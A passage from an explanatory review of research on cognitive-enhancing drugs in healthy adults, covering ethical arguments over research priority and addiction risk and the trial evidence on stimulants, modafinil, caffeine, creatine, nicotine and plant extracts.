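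A search of this kind depends on measuring the right trait. An earlier study by Lam's group, published in 2017, had also proposed nootropic targets, using a method that pools data on related traits to increase statistical power. Hill (2018) argued in *A Further Comment on 'Large-Scale Cognitive GWAS Meta-Analysis'* that the resulting trait was genetically closer to education than to cognitive ability. Lam's group did not dispute that the trait had a genetic correlation of one with three measures of education, but maintained that the associations were specific to cognitive ability. People stay in education for many reasons, including persistence and good health, so a drug aimed at a gene that affects how long they stay might not improve their reasoning.

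Genetic searches have identified possible drug targets, which weakens the claim that there is nowhere to look. But a drug aimed at one of these targets must still reach the brain, act in adults and improve thinking in a trial.

### Schleim and Quednow's critique

In their 2018 paper *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?*, Stephan Schleim and Boris Quednow made a pessimistic case that did not rely on evolution. They rejected what they called the pharmacological optimism hypothesis, the assumption that drugs can improve healthy people's intellectual performance. Early writers on enhancement had expected new drugs for dementia and attention disorders to help healthy people too, but most of those drugs never arrived, and many companies closed their psychiatric laboratories. The debate was still about amphetamine (first made in the late 19th century), methylphenidate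 (from the 1940s) and modafinil (from the 1970s).

People who hold this view argue mainly that improving thinking should be harder in healthy people, where even the goal is unclear, than in patients. Researchers treating patients know what they are trying to improve and have validated tests to measure it, yet most of the drugs tested have done little for patients' thinking.

A drug that fails in dementia might still help a healthy brain, though a healthy brain has less room for improvement. The failures in dementia patients are good evidence that scientists don't understand thinking well enough to design drugs for it, but weaker evidence about how much improvement is possible.

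Schleim and Quednow also rejected the idea that enhancement is common and growing. American production of methylphenidate and amphetamine rose from about 100,000 kg in all of the 1990s to at least 134,000 kg a year from 2013, but they attribute this mainly to medical prescriptions. In one survey they cite, 16.2% of respondents had ever used prescription stimulants nonmedically, but only 2.5% did so at least two or three times a week. If the drugs made healthy people much more capable, more of those who tried them would probably have continued, although side effects, cost and fear of the law could also have put them off.

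### What would count against the view

A single mutation that made its carriers much more intelligent and left them healthy would be the most direct evidence against Algernon's law. Cholesterol researchers have found a comparable case in rare mutations that disable a gene called PCSK9. Carriers have very low LDL cholesterol with no apparent harm, and companies then developed drugs that copy the effect. Studies could look for an equivalent by sequencing the whole genomes of very intelligent people, though a rare mutation might be too recent to have spread.

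A drug could also refute the view directly if it produced a broad, lasting gain in rested, healthy adults, including those already above average. Researchers would need to look for losses as carefully as for gains, in abilities such as creativity, face recognition and awareness of surroundings. A broad gain of 10 points with no such losses would be very hard to reconcile with the law, unless the drug worked through one of Bostrom and Sandberg's exceptions. A gain of 2 points would be consistent with the law, because evolution could easily have failed to produce such a small improvement.

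## The view that healthy people should not come first

Many doctors and ethicists would give enhancement a low priority even if they expected research to produce better drugs. They argue that sick people have a stronger claim on research money and that healthy volunteers would take risks without any medical benefit. They also worry that if a drug worked, other people would feel pressured to take it.

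### Patients and volunteers

Forlini, Gauthier and Racine (2013), in *Should physicians prescribe cognitive enhancers to healthy individuals?*, argue that finite resources should go to patients first. Treating dementia, for example, seems much more important than giving a healthy student a few extra IQ points. *Neuroethical Issues in Cognitive Enhancement* (2011) put the number of people with dementia in the UK at 700,000 and the cost of long-term care at £4.6 billion, which was expected to reach £10.9 billion by 2031. By one estimate it cites, a treatment that reduced severe cognitive impairment in older people by 1% a year would cancel out the effect of ageing on those costs.

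Heinz, Kipke and colleagues (2012) call enhancement a "luxury problem" in *Cognitive neuroenhancement*. They report that every national or ethics commission that has ranked healthcare priorities has given improving human qualities low priority or none. They concede that this isn't a strong argument against the research, though they think it reveals a widespread moral intuition.

The risk to healthy volunteers matters because they can only stay healthy or get worse, whereas a patient may get better. Patients with debilitating symptoms often accept side effects that would be unreasonable for someone with nothing to treat. Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, warn that risks established in patients may not apply to enhancement, and that healthy people might increase their use over time.

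Scarce funding is a better reason to spend little on enhancement research than to spend nothing. Governments fund astronomy and sports science while people are dying of cancer, so they don't always put patients first. By Altman's estimates, moving 1% of the money for Alzheimer's research to enhancement would nearly double enhancement funding, even using his highest figure for it.

### Why a drug that improves learning might be addictive

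Heinz and colleagues argue that the risk of addiction comes with the goal of improving thinking with drugs, and that better drugs will not remove it. Addictive drugs release dopamine in the brain's reward system, especially in the ventral striatum, and people learn to want the drug and anything they associate with it. Food, sex and conversation raise dopamine by about 50–100%, whereas amphetamine, cocaine, methylphenidate and modafinil raise it by 175–1,000%. Unlike the response to ordinary pleasures, the response to these drugs doesn't fade with repetition. The brain compensates by reducing its dopamine receptors, which makes ordinary pleasures even less rewarding.

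Learning from reward depends on the dopamine system that also produces addiction. According to Heinz and colleagues, fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depends on this system too and is associated with dopamine function in the ventral striatum. They conclude that a drug to improve either one must act on the same system. They see no advantage over study and practice if the drug affects dopamine no more than an ordinary reward does, and a substantial risk of addiction if its effect is larger.

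This reasoning has two gaps. A drug with a mild effect could still be useful if it added to the benefit of practice or gave the same benefit in half the time. A drug might also improve thinking without releasing much dopamine in the ventral striatum. Heinz and colleagues distinguish coffee from modafinil by saying that coffee releases dopamine only in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. If coffee can do this, a better drug might too. Donepezil and growth factors act mainly on systems other than dopamine.

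The evidence on existing drugs is worrying but imprecise. The European Medicines Agency listed 485 reports of misuse, tolerance or addiction involving modafinil, but the rate is hard to estimate without the number of users. In *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, Hannah Maslen, Nadira Faulmüller and Julian Savulescu cite a better figure from an American survey, in which almost one in twenty nonmedical users of prescription stimulants met the criteria for dependence or abuse. Some of those users wanted a high, so the rate among people who only want to study may be lower.

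Heinz and colleagues accept that only research could prove them wrong, but they doubt that anyone could justify it. If one user in 100 became addicted, researchers would have to give the drug to about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and on average they would cause three. They could exclude people who seem vulnerable, but no single factor reliably predicts who will become addicted. But this position lets a suspected danger prevent the study that would measure it. Shaw (2012), in *Neuroenhancers, addiction and research ethics*, rejects their position and defends both assumptions that Heinz and colleagues attack: that enhancers will be safe and that research on them poses no particular ethical problem.

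### Pressure and fairness

An employer might require staff to take a drug. Maslen and colleagues quote surgeons who compare such a rule to compulsory handwashing and ask why hospitals that encourage naps and caffeine should not encourage other stimulants. The US Air Force already allows its pilots to use modafinil. Maslen and colleagues think an employer might legitimately require a very safe and effective drug where lives are at stake, but that a drug that caused dependence would infringe a worker's autonomy much more seriously.

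Indirect pressure is harder to prevent. If two equally good candidates compete for a job and one takes a drug that helps, the other has a reason to take it too. Once both do, neither has an advantage and both bear the side effects. Merely believing that others take the drug could be enough to start this, and students already overestimate how many of their classmates use stimulants. Heinz and colleagues add that a society would have to permit widespread use before anyone could study the pressure it creates, and could not then simply reverse the change. They think doping in sport already provides enough evidence of that pressure.

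This objection is strongest where people compete for a fixed number of places. But a surgeon who makes fewer mistakes helps her patients even if every other surgeon takes the same pill.

Critics also fear that rich people would get the drugs first and increase their advantage. Price may not be the main obstacle, because some of these drugs cost about as much as a cup of coffee. Drugs that help weaker performers most would narrow the gap in ability, although Maslen and colleagues point out that some people with good memories are poor and some with bad memories are rich. They suggest that a government could give priority to the worst off, which would make the objection an argument about how to distribute the drugs.

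Whether enhancement is cheating depends partly on what the drug does. Maslen and colleagues contrast a drug that lets someone work longer at their usual standard with one that makes their work much better. People who value natural talent may object only to the second, while those who value effort may object more to a drug that makes dull work enjoyable.

### Replies to the case for low priority

Supporters of research point out that people take these drugs anyway. In the survey reported by Milin and colleagues, 3.7% of German adults took prescription drugs to think better, which would be about 2.5 million people nationally. A trial might expose a few hundred. Refusing the trial protects those volunteers but leaves the millions of existing users without reliable information. When Henry Greely and colleagues called for research in 2008, they wrote that "Good policy is based on good information"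 (reported in Medical Xpress, 2008). This argument supports long-term studies of existing drugs much more than a search for new ones that nobody takes yet.

Another reply is that medicine already accepts research on healthy people. A press release from the Society for Neuroscience (2005) treats vaccines as a form of enhancement that society has accepted. Vaccine trials expose healthy volunteers to some risk, but the aim is to prevent disease rather than to improve thinking. Contraceptives are a closer parallel because they help healthy women live as they choose, although they also prevent the medical risks of pregnancy. Both examples undermine the idea that a trial is ethical only if the volunteers are ill, but they don't show that a gain in thinking is worth as much as protection from measles or control over having children.

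The drugs might also benefit people who never take them. *Neuroethical Issues in Cognitive Enhancement* mentions air traffic controllers, soldiers and surgeons, whose alertness keeps others safe. Most of these examples involve tired people, so they support using drugs to restore normal thinking. If a rested person took the drug, the benefit to others would come from better work, such as a scientist solving a problem sooner.

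Heinz and colleagues doubt this benefit would be large. They cite findings that IQ explains about 16% of the differences in job performance and no more than 3.1% of those in unemployment. They also note that average IQ scores in industrialised countries have risen by more than 15 points since the Second World War without a matching fall in social problems.

The 16% figure makes the link look weaker than it is, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 (0.4² = 0.16). If IQ causes the difference, a gain of 15 points would raise job performance by 0.4 standard deviations and move an average worker above about 66% of colleagues. A gain of 3 points would raise it by only 0.08 and move the same worker above 53%. A drug with a small effect would therefore probably bring a modest benefit, but a much stronger one could bring a large benefit.

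### Who should pay for research

Forlini, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Navigating the enhancement landscape*, ask whether society should pay for studies that might improve the lives of people who are already healthy. They say nobody has studied how well enhancers work, or how safe they are, for lifestyle use. That claim overlooks the single-dose trials but is fair about long-term safety.

A government has more choices than simply paying or refusing:

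| Policy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fund and approve no studies | Puts no volunteers at risk and saves money for patients | People go on taking the drugs without safety data |
| Follow people who already take the drugs | Exposes nobody to a new risk | Users differ from non-users, so the drug's own effect is unclear |
| Leave trials to private money | Takes nothing from public research on disease | Sellers have an interest in short trials and favourable results |
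| Pay for randomised trials | Gives the best evidence on both benefits and harms | Puts volunteers at risk, uses public money and may encourage use |

Heinz and colleagues come closest to the first policy. The research Greely and colleagues wanted would require both surveys and trials. Someone who considers enhancement a low priority could reasonably choose to follow people who already take the drugs. Researchers could do this cheaply with large numbers of people, which would help them find severe or rare harms. But they would struggle to measure a gain of 2 or 3 IQ points this way, because students who take stimulants may differ from their classmates by more than that before they start.

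Maslen and colleagues proposed an "ethical agenda" of six kinds of study, each meant to help settle a moral dispute. They consider long-term safety the most pressing, since it bears on whether shops should sell the drugs and whether employers may require them. They also want to know how each drug affects the worst off, and which abilities it improves or impairs. A better understanding of the biology of mental disorders would help to distinguish treatment from enhancement.

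The last item is "personalised enhancement", which means predicting what a given drug will do for a given person. This could make existing drugs more useful than they appear from their average effects. A drug that added 6 points for a quarter of people and took 1 point from everyone else would have an average effect of less than 1 point, but it would be well worth taking for anyone who knew they would gain.

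### What surveys find about public attitudes

*Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 40 studies of what people outside the academic debate think of these drugs. Their most common concerns were safety, coercion and fairness, and ethicists' concerns are much the same. Non-users worried more than users about safety and fairness, but both groups overestimated how much the drugs help.

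Safety seems to matter most. In a study of 1,547 German school pupils and university students, the majority would consider taking an enhancer only if it was certain to be safe. Two surveys of students at a British university found that moral objections came mostly from beliefs about risk. If that is true more widely, a safe drug would meet much less opposition than today's drugs do. But some of the resistance has other sources, since the British students also objected more to artificial substances than natural ones, and more to injections than pills.

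In an online experiment, 4,011 Americans and Canadians found the same side effects more acceptable when a drug was a necessary therapy than when it was an enhancement. This supports Heinz and colleagues' claim that a preference for treatment is widespread. Doctors in North America and Germany were also less comfortable giving enhancers to young adults than to older patients.

These findings are limited because most of the studies surveyed students, often whoever was willing to answer, and all date from 2014 or earlier. The questions were mainly about whether people would take or accept the drugs. A taxpayer could object to students using Ritalin before exams and still want the government to study its effects on them.

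### Whether these views have influenced decisions

The claim that enhancement is wrong is separate from the claim that it is a low priority. Leon Kass, a critic of enhancement, wrote that achievements gained through drugs seem "cheap" because people should have to work for them. Others say that such drugs make people less authentic, or that smarter wrongdoers could do more harm. Critics writing in The Conversation say that releasing a technology without considering its social effects is like selling a medicine without clinical trials. Some of these objections would apply even if the drug were perfectly safe and the research cost the public nothing.

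Heinz and colleagues call enhancement a luxury, which is a judgement about priority. They also make an argument about social pressure, which is an objection to the drugs themselves. Someone who only ranks enhancement low has no reason to object if a philanthropist pays for a trial with money that would never have gone to patients.

There seems to be no direct evidence that either claim has led a funder to reject a proposal. Altman's search of American government grants found no project on enhancement in healthy people, which could be because funders put patients first or because scientists never applied. Ricci (2020), in *Pharmacological Human Enhancement*, notes that bioethics authorities have issued opinions and recommendations on these drugs, but these do not necessarily affect funding. DARPA's spending on alertness in healthy soldiers shows that good health alone doesn't rule out funding.

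Ethics committees have approved some trials of stimulants and modafinil in healthy adults. Most of these trials were short, perhaps because committees were reluctant to approve longer exposure. But short trials are also cheaper and easier to run, and it is unclear from the published record how much each reason mattered.

US rules limit which objections a committee can use. Kusterbeck's *Ethical Debate over Research on Enhancement of Brain Function*, which is mainly about brain devices, quotes an ethicist, McNair, who says that the most conservative committee would accept no risk when there is nothing to treat, but that committees must also respect a volunteer's right to decide. Under federal regulations, committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a research risk. An American committee could therefore reject a trial because the drug might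 be addictive, but it should not do so because a good result might put pressure on other people to take the drug.

Records of rejected applications would provide better evidence. If committees had repeatedly turned down long trials in healthy adults, or if funders' reviewers had marked down good proposals because the participants weren't ill, ethics would explain part of the neglect. If hardly anyone had applied, the explanation would have to be what scientists and companies expected to gain from trying.

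## Whether stimulants and supplements improve thinking

People debating why so little research happens assume that today's drugs do little for rested, healthy adults, and the trials mostly support this. On average, methylphenidate slightly improves scores on laboratory tests, and modafinil improves them less. The estimate for amphetamine is too imprecise to show whether it helps. When researchers set harder problems, people on these drugs worked longer without clearly doing better.

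### How the drugs act

Methylphenidate and amphetamine raise levels of dopamine and norepinephrine between nerve cells. Modafinil's action is harder to explain. It blocks the transporter that carries dopamine back into the cell, but only weakly, which is probably why it has less potential for abuse. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) adds that modafinil raises glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, in some regions and lowers GABA, the main inhibitory one, in others. According to *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), it also seems to activate the orexin system, which helps keep people awake.

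Caffeine acts mainly on adenosine receptors. Nicotine activates one class of acetylcholine receptors, some of which are on cells that release dopamine.

Roberts and colleagues write that nobody knows exactly how the three prescription drugs improve thinking. Part of the effect may be indirect. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* raises the possibility that memory improves because people are more alert, since someone who pays attention to a list of words will remember more of them. Motivation may also matter. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* cites research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made monotonous tasks, such as mathematical exercises, more interesting to students.

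### The inverted U

Too little dopamine makes it hard to focus. Too much can make people impulsive and weaken their control over their thinking (Schifano, Bonaccorso and colleagues, 2025, *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*). Performance therefore rises and then falls as dopamine increases, so a drug's effect depends on how much dopamine a person starts with.

In a simple model, a drug's effect depends heavily on the person's starting dopamine level. Suppose performance falls by the square of the distance from the best level, and a pill adds 1 unit of dopamine. For someone who starts 2 units too low, the performance shortfall drops from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. Someone who starts 1 unit too low gains 1, while someone already at the best level loses 1. In a trial with equal numbers of these last two groups, the average effect would be zero, even though the drug had changed everyone's score.

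Roberts and colleagues use this idea to explain why stimulants help people with ADHD, who tend to have low levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, more than healthy people. Differences among healthy people fit the curve too. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, cite studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in weak performers and impaired it in strong ones.

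*Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* proposes a mechanism by which the drug could slow learning in some people and speed it in others. Dopamine cells fire in short bursts that help the brain learn from rewards, on top of a steady background level. In people who release a lot of dopamine, methylphenidate may raise the background so much that the bursts stand out less, which slows learning. In people who release little, it may make each burst last longer, which speeds learning.

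Researchers have often used working memory as a stand-in for dopamine, because measuring dopamine directly requires a PET scan with a radioactive tracer. But in the brain-imaging study *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023) found evidence that working memory capacity is unrelated to how fast a person makes dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Studies that sorted people by working memory may therefore not have sorted them by dopamine.

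Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, scanned 100 participants to measure how quickly they made dopamine. On different days, each person took methylphenidate, a placebo or a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, then learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture. Methylphenidate improved accuracy and the blocker reduced it. If anything, methylphenidate sped up trial-and-error learning more in people who already made dopamine quickly, the opposite of what the simple curve predicts, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An earlier PET study, *Striatal dopamine dissociates methylphenidate effects on value-based versus surprise-based reversal learning*, also found that the drug's effect depended on dopamine synthesis.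 The paper urges caution about using stimulants for enhancement because people respond so differently.

Some of the advantage for weak performers may be a statistical artefact. People who score badly on placebo do so partly because they are having a bad day, so they would tend to score better on the drug day even if the capsule were empty. The inverted U remains a reasonable explanation for the small average effects, but nobody can yet use it to tell which side of the peak a person is on without a scan.

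### The current pooled estimates

Roberts and colleagues analysed each drug separately in rested adults. Their search ran to November 2019 and found 47 usable studies, one of which was used in more than one analysis. No later analysis seems to have pooled trials of all three drugs, so theirs is still the current estimate. The last column gives each SMD in points on an IQ-style scale, though the studies tested memory, attention and self-control rather than intelligence.

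| Drug | Studies | SMD | 95% confidence interval | Points on a scale like IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 3.2 |

Dextroamphetamine, the more active form of amphetamine, had the same average effect as methylphenidate, but its results varied so much between studies that the interval runs from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 points. Roberts and colleagues report no evidence of an effect but acknowledge that there may have been too little data to detect one.

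The modafinil data support a firmer conclusion. Roberts and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether modafinil's overall effect was reliably below 0.2, and found that it was, though only just (p = 0.05). *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* reports almost the same average effect, 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.15. Doubling the dose from 100 to 200 mg made no significant difference.

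Methylphenidate's gains were concentrated in recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (0.27). The recall figure comes from only four studies. The result for inhibitory control stops being statistically significant if any one of four particular studies is left out.

Several of the reviewers' choices probably favoured the drugs. When a study reported several results, they used those from the highest dose, the hardest version of the task, and the time nearest the drug's peak in the blood. But using the highest dose could have worked against a drug if some people received more than the dose that worked best for them.

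Missing data are a bigger concern. Another 22 papers met the criteria but did not report the necessary figures, and their authors did not supply them. Many of these papers described null results. As a rough guide, if all 22 had found zero effect and every study counted equally, the averages would shrink by about a third (47/69 = 0.68), to 0.14 for methylphenidate and 0.08 for modafinil. A standard test found no significant sign of publication bias, but it could include only the studies with usable data.

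### What happens after a correction for publication bias

Ilieva and colleagues pooled studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine and averaged the results separately for each mental ability. They also estimated how much publication bias had inflated each average. Small studies are imprecise, so by chance some should find large gains and roughly as many should find little gain or even a loss. If the disappointing small studies are missing, researchers have probably left them unpublished. A method called trim and fill removes the most extreme positive results, recalculates the average, then restores those results and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side of the new average.

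| Ability | Studies | SMD | SMD after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control | 24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Working memory | 20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Memory tested within half an hour | 12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Memory tested an hour to a week later | 11 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

After the correction, only inhibitory control and delayed memory still showed a significant gain. The result for memory within half an hour was especially weak, since two more studies with no effect would have made the original average non-significant.

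The result for delayed memory is the most interesting, because a student who takes a stimulant while revising wants to remember the material days later. The six largest effects all came from one laboratory, which gave men a low dose of amphetamine (10 mg) and in most cases tested them after a day or more. The average effect was 0.64 in studies with low doses and 0.20 in studies with higher doses. Most of the higher-dose studies came from other laboratories, which tested both sexes after about two hours. Low doses might work better, which would fit the inverted U, but the difference could also be due to the longer delay, the choice of men, or something particular to that laboratory. If the true effects differed between studies, the correction may have lowered the estimate too much.

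Roberts's amphetamine results do not support a large effect on memory. The three studies of recall showed an average effect of −0.10, slightly worse than placebo, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.11. Roberts and colleagues also cite an earlier pooled analysis in which stimulants made people more accurate on tests of processing speed but did not improve their planning or decision-making.

### Trials that compared drugs or doses directly

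Pooled averages combine results from different tests, doses and volunteers. In a 2020 trial, Repantis and colleagues instead compared three drugs under the same conditions in 48 rested men. Each man took a placebo on one day and one drug on another, with 16 men per drug: 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or 200 mg of caffeine. The tests began 90 minutes later and covered memory, reasoning, mental speed, creativity and sustained attention.

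Methylphenidate had the clearest effect, which appeared the next day. The men had learned 72 words, and when researchers telephoned them 24 hours later, they recalled an average of 20.7 after methylphenidate and 14.1 after placebo. Relative to the variation between people, that is a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 0.7. The men also recalled more words from a second list, which they heard instead of read, but that gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the study's 45 comparisons. Reasoning did not improve significantly.

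In the trial of 16 men, caffeine sped up reactions on the attention test, and modafinil had no significant effect on any ability tested. But a trial that small would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as modafinil's pooled average of 0.12. None of the drugs made any ability significantly worse.

Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, compared 10, 20 and 40 mg of methylphenidate with placebo in 36 rested young men. They found no difference on any mental test, although everyone got a perfect score for correct answers on the sustained-attention test, so that score could not improve. The men on 20 or 40 mg reported greater wellbeing than those on placebo, which Batistela and colleagues think may explain why people believe the drug improves their thinking. With only nine men in each group, the trial could have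 missed a moderate improvement.

In PsyPost, Setionago (2025) described a newer trial in which a low dose of methylphenidate improved accuracy on some memory tasks but not overall cognitive performance. All three trials fit the pooled finding that when methylphenidate helps rested adults, it mainly improves memory.

### Harder problems and longer effort

Remembering words is a small part of most jobs. Bowman and colleagues wanted a task closer to the problems people face at work, such as planning a delivery route or dividing a budget, so they used the knapsack problem. The player sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit.

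Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $12, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $9 each. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, for $18. The obvious method is to start with the item worth the most per kilogram, but that is the $12 item, and nothing else fits after it. With more items, the number of combinations grows very quickly, and a person needs a systematic approach.

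Forty people aged 18 to 35 took part in a double-blind crossover trial. Over four sessions at least a week apart, they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per session. In each session they attempted eight problems twice, with a four-minute limit that they almost never reached.

The participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But each attempt took about 29 seconds longer on methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine, and participants on either drug moved six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack. Modafinil had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones after placebo.

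People chose items worth slightly less when they were on the drugs. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased effort but reduced its quality, which they define as the average value gained per move. Part of that reduction is arithmetic, because anyone who makes more moves and ends up with the same value has gained less per move. But people's first full knapsack was also further from the best answer on the drugs. This is better evidence of less systematic thinking, because it does not depend on how many moves came afterwards.

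The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), lists accuracy as the main outcome and closeness to the best value as a secondary one. The drugs made no significant difference to accuracy, and the small loss of value deserves less weight because it was a secondary outcome.

The trial also found that people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, while those below average on placebo tended to gain more. Random variation would weaken the correlation between people's scores on different days, but would not normally make it negative. One possible explanation is the inverted U, since strong performers might already have been near the best dopamine level.

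That explanation is less convincing because people who did relatively well on either methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine tended to do relatively badly on the other, even though the two drugs act in similar ways. The trial had only 40 participants, so the reversal needs to appear in another trial before anyone relies on it. Participants also took standard laboratory tests, but their results did not predict who would do better or worse on the drugs, which is a reason to doubt that a gain on such a test will carry over to a complicated job.

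A trial in chess players also found that stimulants slowed people down. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 men 200 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of caffeine or placebo twice a day, again in a crossover design. The men played 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to each player's strength.

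Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results. All three made players think longer, so more of them ran out of time. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. Mihailov and Savulescu put the improvement at 3 to 4 percentage points and note that caffeine did about as well as the prescription drugs.

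Leaving out those games makes the comparison less fair. The drugs caused some of the losses on time, and players probably run out of time most often in difficult positions. Removing these games could therefore remove more bad results from the drug days than from the placebo days. The researchers also found an improvement when they kept every game and adjusted for its length, but the drugs themselves changed game length.

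Franke and colleagues think more careful decisions might help when there is no time pressure. The knapsack trial partly tests this, because hardly anyone ran out of time, and the extra time people spent still did not produce more correct answers. Mihailov and Savulescu suggest that the chess players simply became less impulsive. Teachers already tell beginners to slow down before they move, and a professional who can think about a position for hours would have little to gain.

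Both trials fixed the task in advance, so they could not measure whether stimulants help people work longer, which is one likely benefit. A student who reads for five hours instead of three may learn more, even if she takes in no more from each page. Ilieva and colleagues suggest that healthy users may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for better thinking. If so, the drugs can help someone with a long, dull task without helping someone stuck on a hard problem.

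### Rested and tired people

Mihailov and Savulescu point out that most research on modafinil has tested whether it helps tired people keep functioning, not whether it improves a rested person's usual performance. In an earlier review summarised by Repantis and colleagues, modafinil kept sleep-deprived people awake and improved their thinking somewhat, but studies of rested people had mixed results and several found no effect. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* likewise reports that amphetamine, methylphenidate and caffeine have larger effects in people who have missed sleep.

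This helps explain the drugs' reputation. A doctor on a night shift may notice a large difference after taking modafinil and conclude that it would also help after a good night's sleep. Mihailov and Savulescu cite evidence that even during sleep deprivation, naps maintain performance better than either modafinil or amphetamine.

Newer drugs for narcolepsy act on wakefulness more directly. Most people with narcolepsy type 1 have lost the brain cells that make orexin, and several companies are developing drugs that activate one of orexin's receptors. Takeda halted trials of one such pill, TAK-994, in 2021 because of liver damage. Its successor, oveporexton, had succeeded in phase 3 trials in patients by 2026.

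Takeda has also tested a related drug, danavorexton, in sleep-deprived healthy adults, and it helped them stay awake. No published trial seems to have tested whether an orexin drug improves thinking in rested, healthy people. Such a trial would be informative because orexin drugs do not work mainly by raising dopamine, so the results for stimulants are a poor guide to their effects.

### Supplements and nicotine

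Among substances sold without a prescription, caffeine has the strongest evidence, though mainly for alertness and reaction time. Caffeine sped up reactions in the trial by Repantis and colleagues, and relief from withdrawal is unlikely to explain this because the researchers excluded men who regularly drank a lot of coffee.

Creatine, which helps cells replenish their energy, looked much more promising in early research on vegetarians. The figure of 10.8 IQ points in Altman's table comes from that research. In 2023 Sandkühler and colleagues published a larger crossover trial in which 123 people, about half of them vegetarians, took 5 g a day for six weeks. They found no clear improvement in reasoning, and a small gain in repeating digits backwards fell just short of statistical significance. Vegetarians benefited no more than meat-eaters. Creatine may still have a small effect, but a gain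 of 10 points now looks very unlikely.

Scientists have studied nicotine often but briefly. GMJ News' *Over 100 Trials on Nicotine and Cognition Show Limited Evidence* (2026) reports that none of the controlled trials followed healthy people who took it regularly to improve their focus. The longest trial, MIND, lasted two years and enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment, whose thinking did not improve significantly. Someone who uses nicotine pouches every day to concentrate is relying on evidence from short experiments and risks becoming dependent.

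The evidence for plant extracts is weaker than it first appears. *Effects of natural extracts in cognitive function of healthy adults* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 trials of 19 extracts, with 2,334 participants. It used a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments that haven't been tested against each other by measuring each against placebo. No extract improved attention more than placebo did.

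For overall cognition, the top-ranked extract came from the root of *Polygala tenuifolia*, a plant used in Chinese medicine. Its SMD of 1.28 would equal 19 points on a scale like IQ, about six times the average for methylphenidate. That figure comes from a single trial of 53 people with an average age of almost 70. The results for the other two extracts that beat placebo on overall cognition also came from one trial each, with 100 and 31 participants.

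A much larger trial tested rosmarinic acid, a compound in lemon balm and rosemary, in 323 older people over 96 weeks. It supplied most of the data on that compound, for which the analysis found an SMD of only 0.12 and no significant benefit. Since the small trials found enormous effects and the large one found almost none, chance and selective publication are more likely explanations than the root being unusually effective.

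The analysis has other faults. Wang and colleagues set out to include only treatments that lasted more than four weeks, yet one of the blueberry trials they included lasted two hours. Many of the participants were over 60, so the results are weak evidence about young adults. There is even less evidence on piracetam, the original nootropic. Roberts and colleagues had planned to analyse it and related drugs but dropped the idea after finding only one eligible study in healthy adults.

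### Harms and use over years

Single doses cause few serious problems in trials. Repantis and colleagues report that their participants tolerated all three drugs well. But researchers screen volunteers for health problems, and a student who buys pills from a friend has usually had no such checks. Batistela and colleagues, for example, recruited 61 men and ended up with 36, after excluding some for abnormal heart tracings, depression or thyroid problems.

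Amphetamine and methylphenidate can raise heart rate and blood pressure, reduce appetite, disturb sleep and, in rare cases, trigger psychosis. Roberts and colleagues consider modafinil safer for the heart than these two, though not free of risk. It can also cause severe skin reactions and make hormonal contraceptives less reliable. All three drugs can cause dependence, though modafinil is probably less likely to.

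Much less is known about the effects of taking these drugs for years. Healthy people might become tolerant, losing the gain but still having the side effects, or they might feel worse than before when they stopped. The pooled results don't show whether either happens, because Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's data from studies that gave repeated doses, to keep them comparable with the others.

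Patients with ADHD take methylphenidate for years, and their records are useful for finding rare harms but less useful for predicting benefits in healthy people, whose dopamine may already be closer to the best level. Patients also usually have a doctor who adjusts the dose and watches for problems, whereas many healthy users choose their own dose and take the drug when they are short of sleep.

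## Whether hormones improve thinking

Rested adults gain little from stimulants. Hormones might do more, because a single hormone can coordinate changes in many tissues. At puberty, for example, sex hormones reshape bones, muscles and the brain over a few years.

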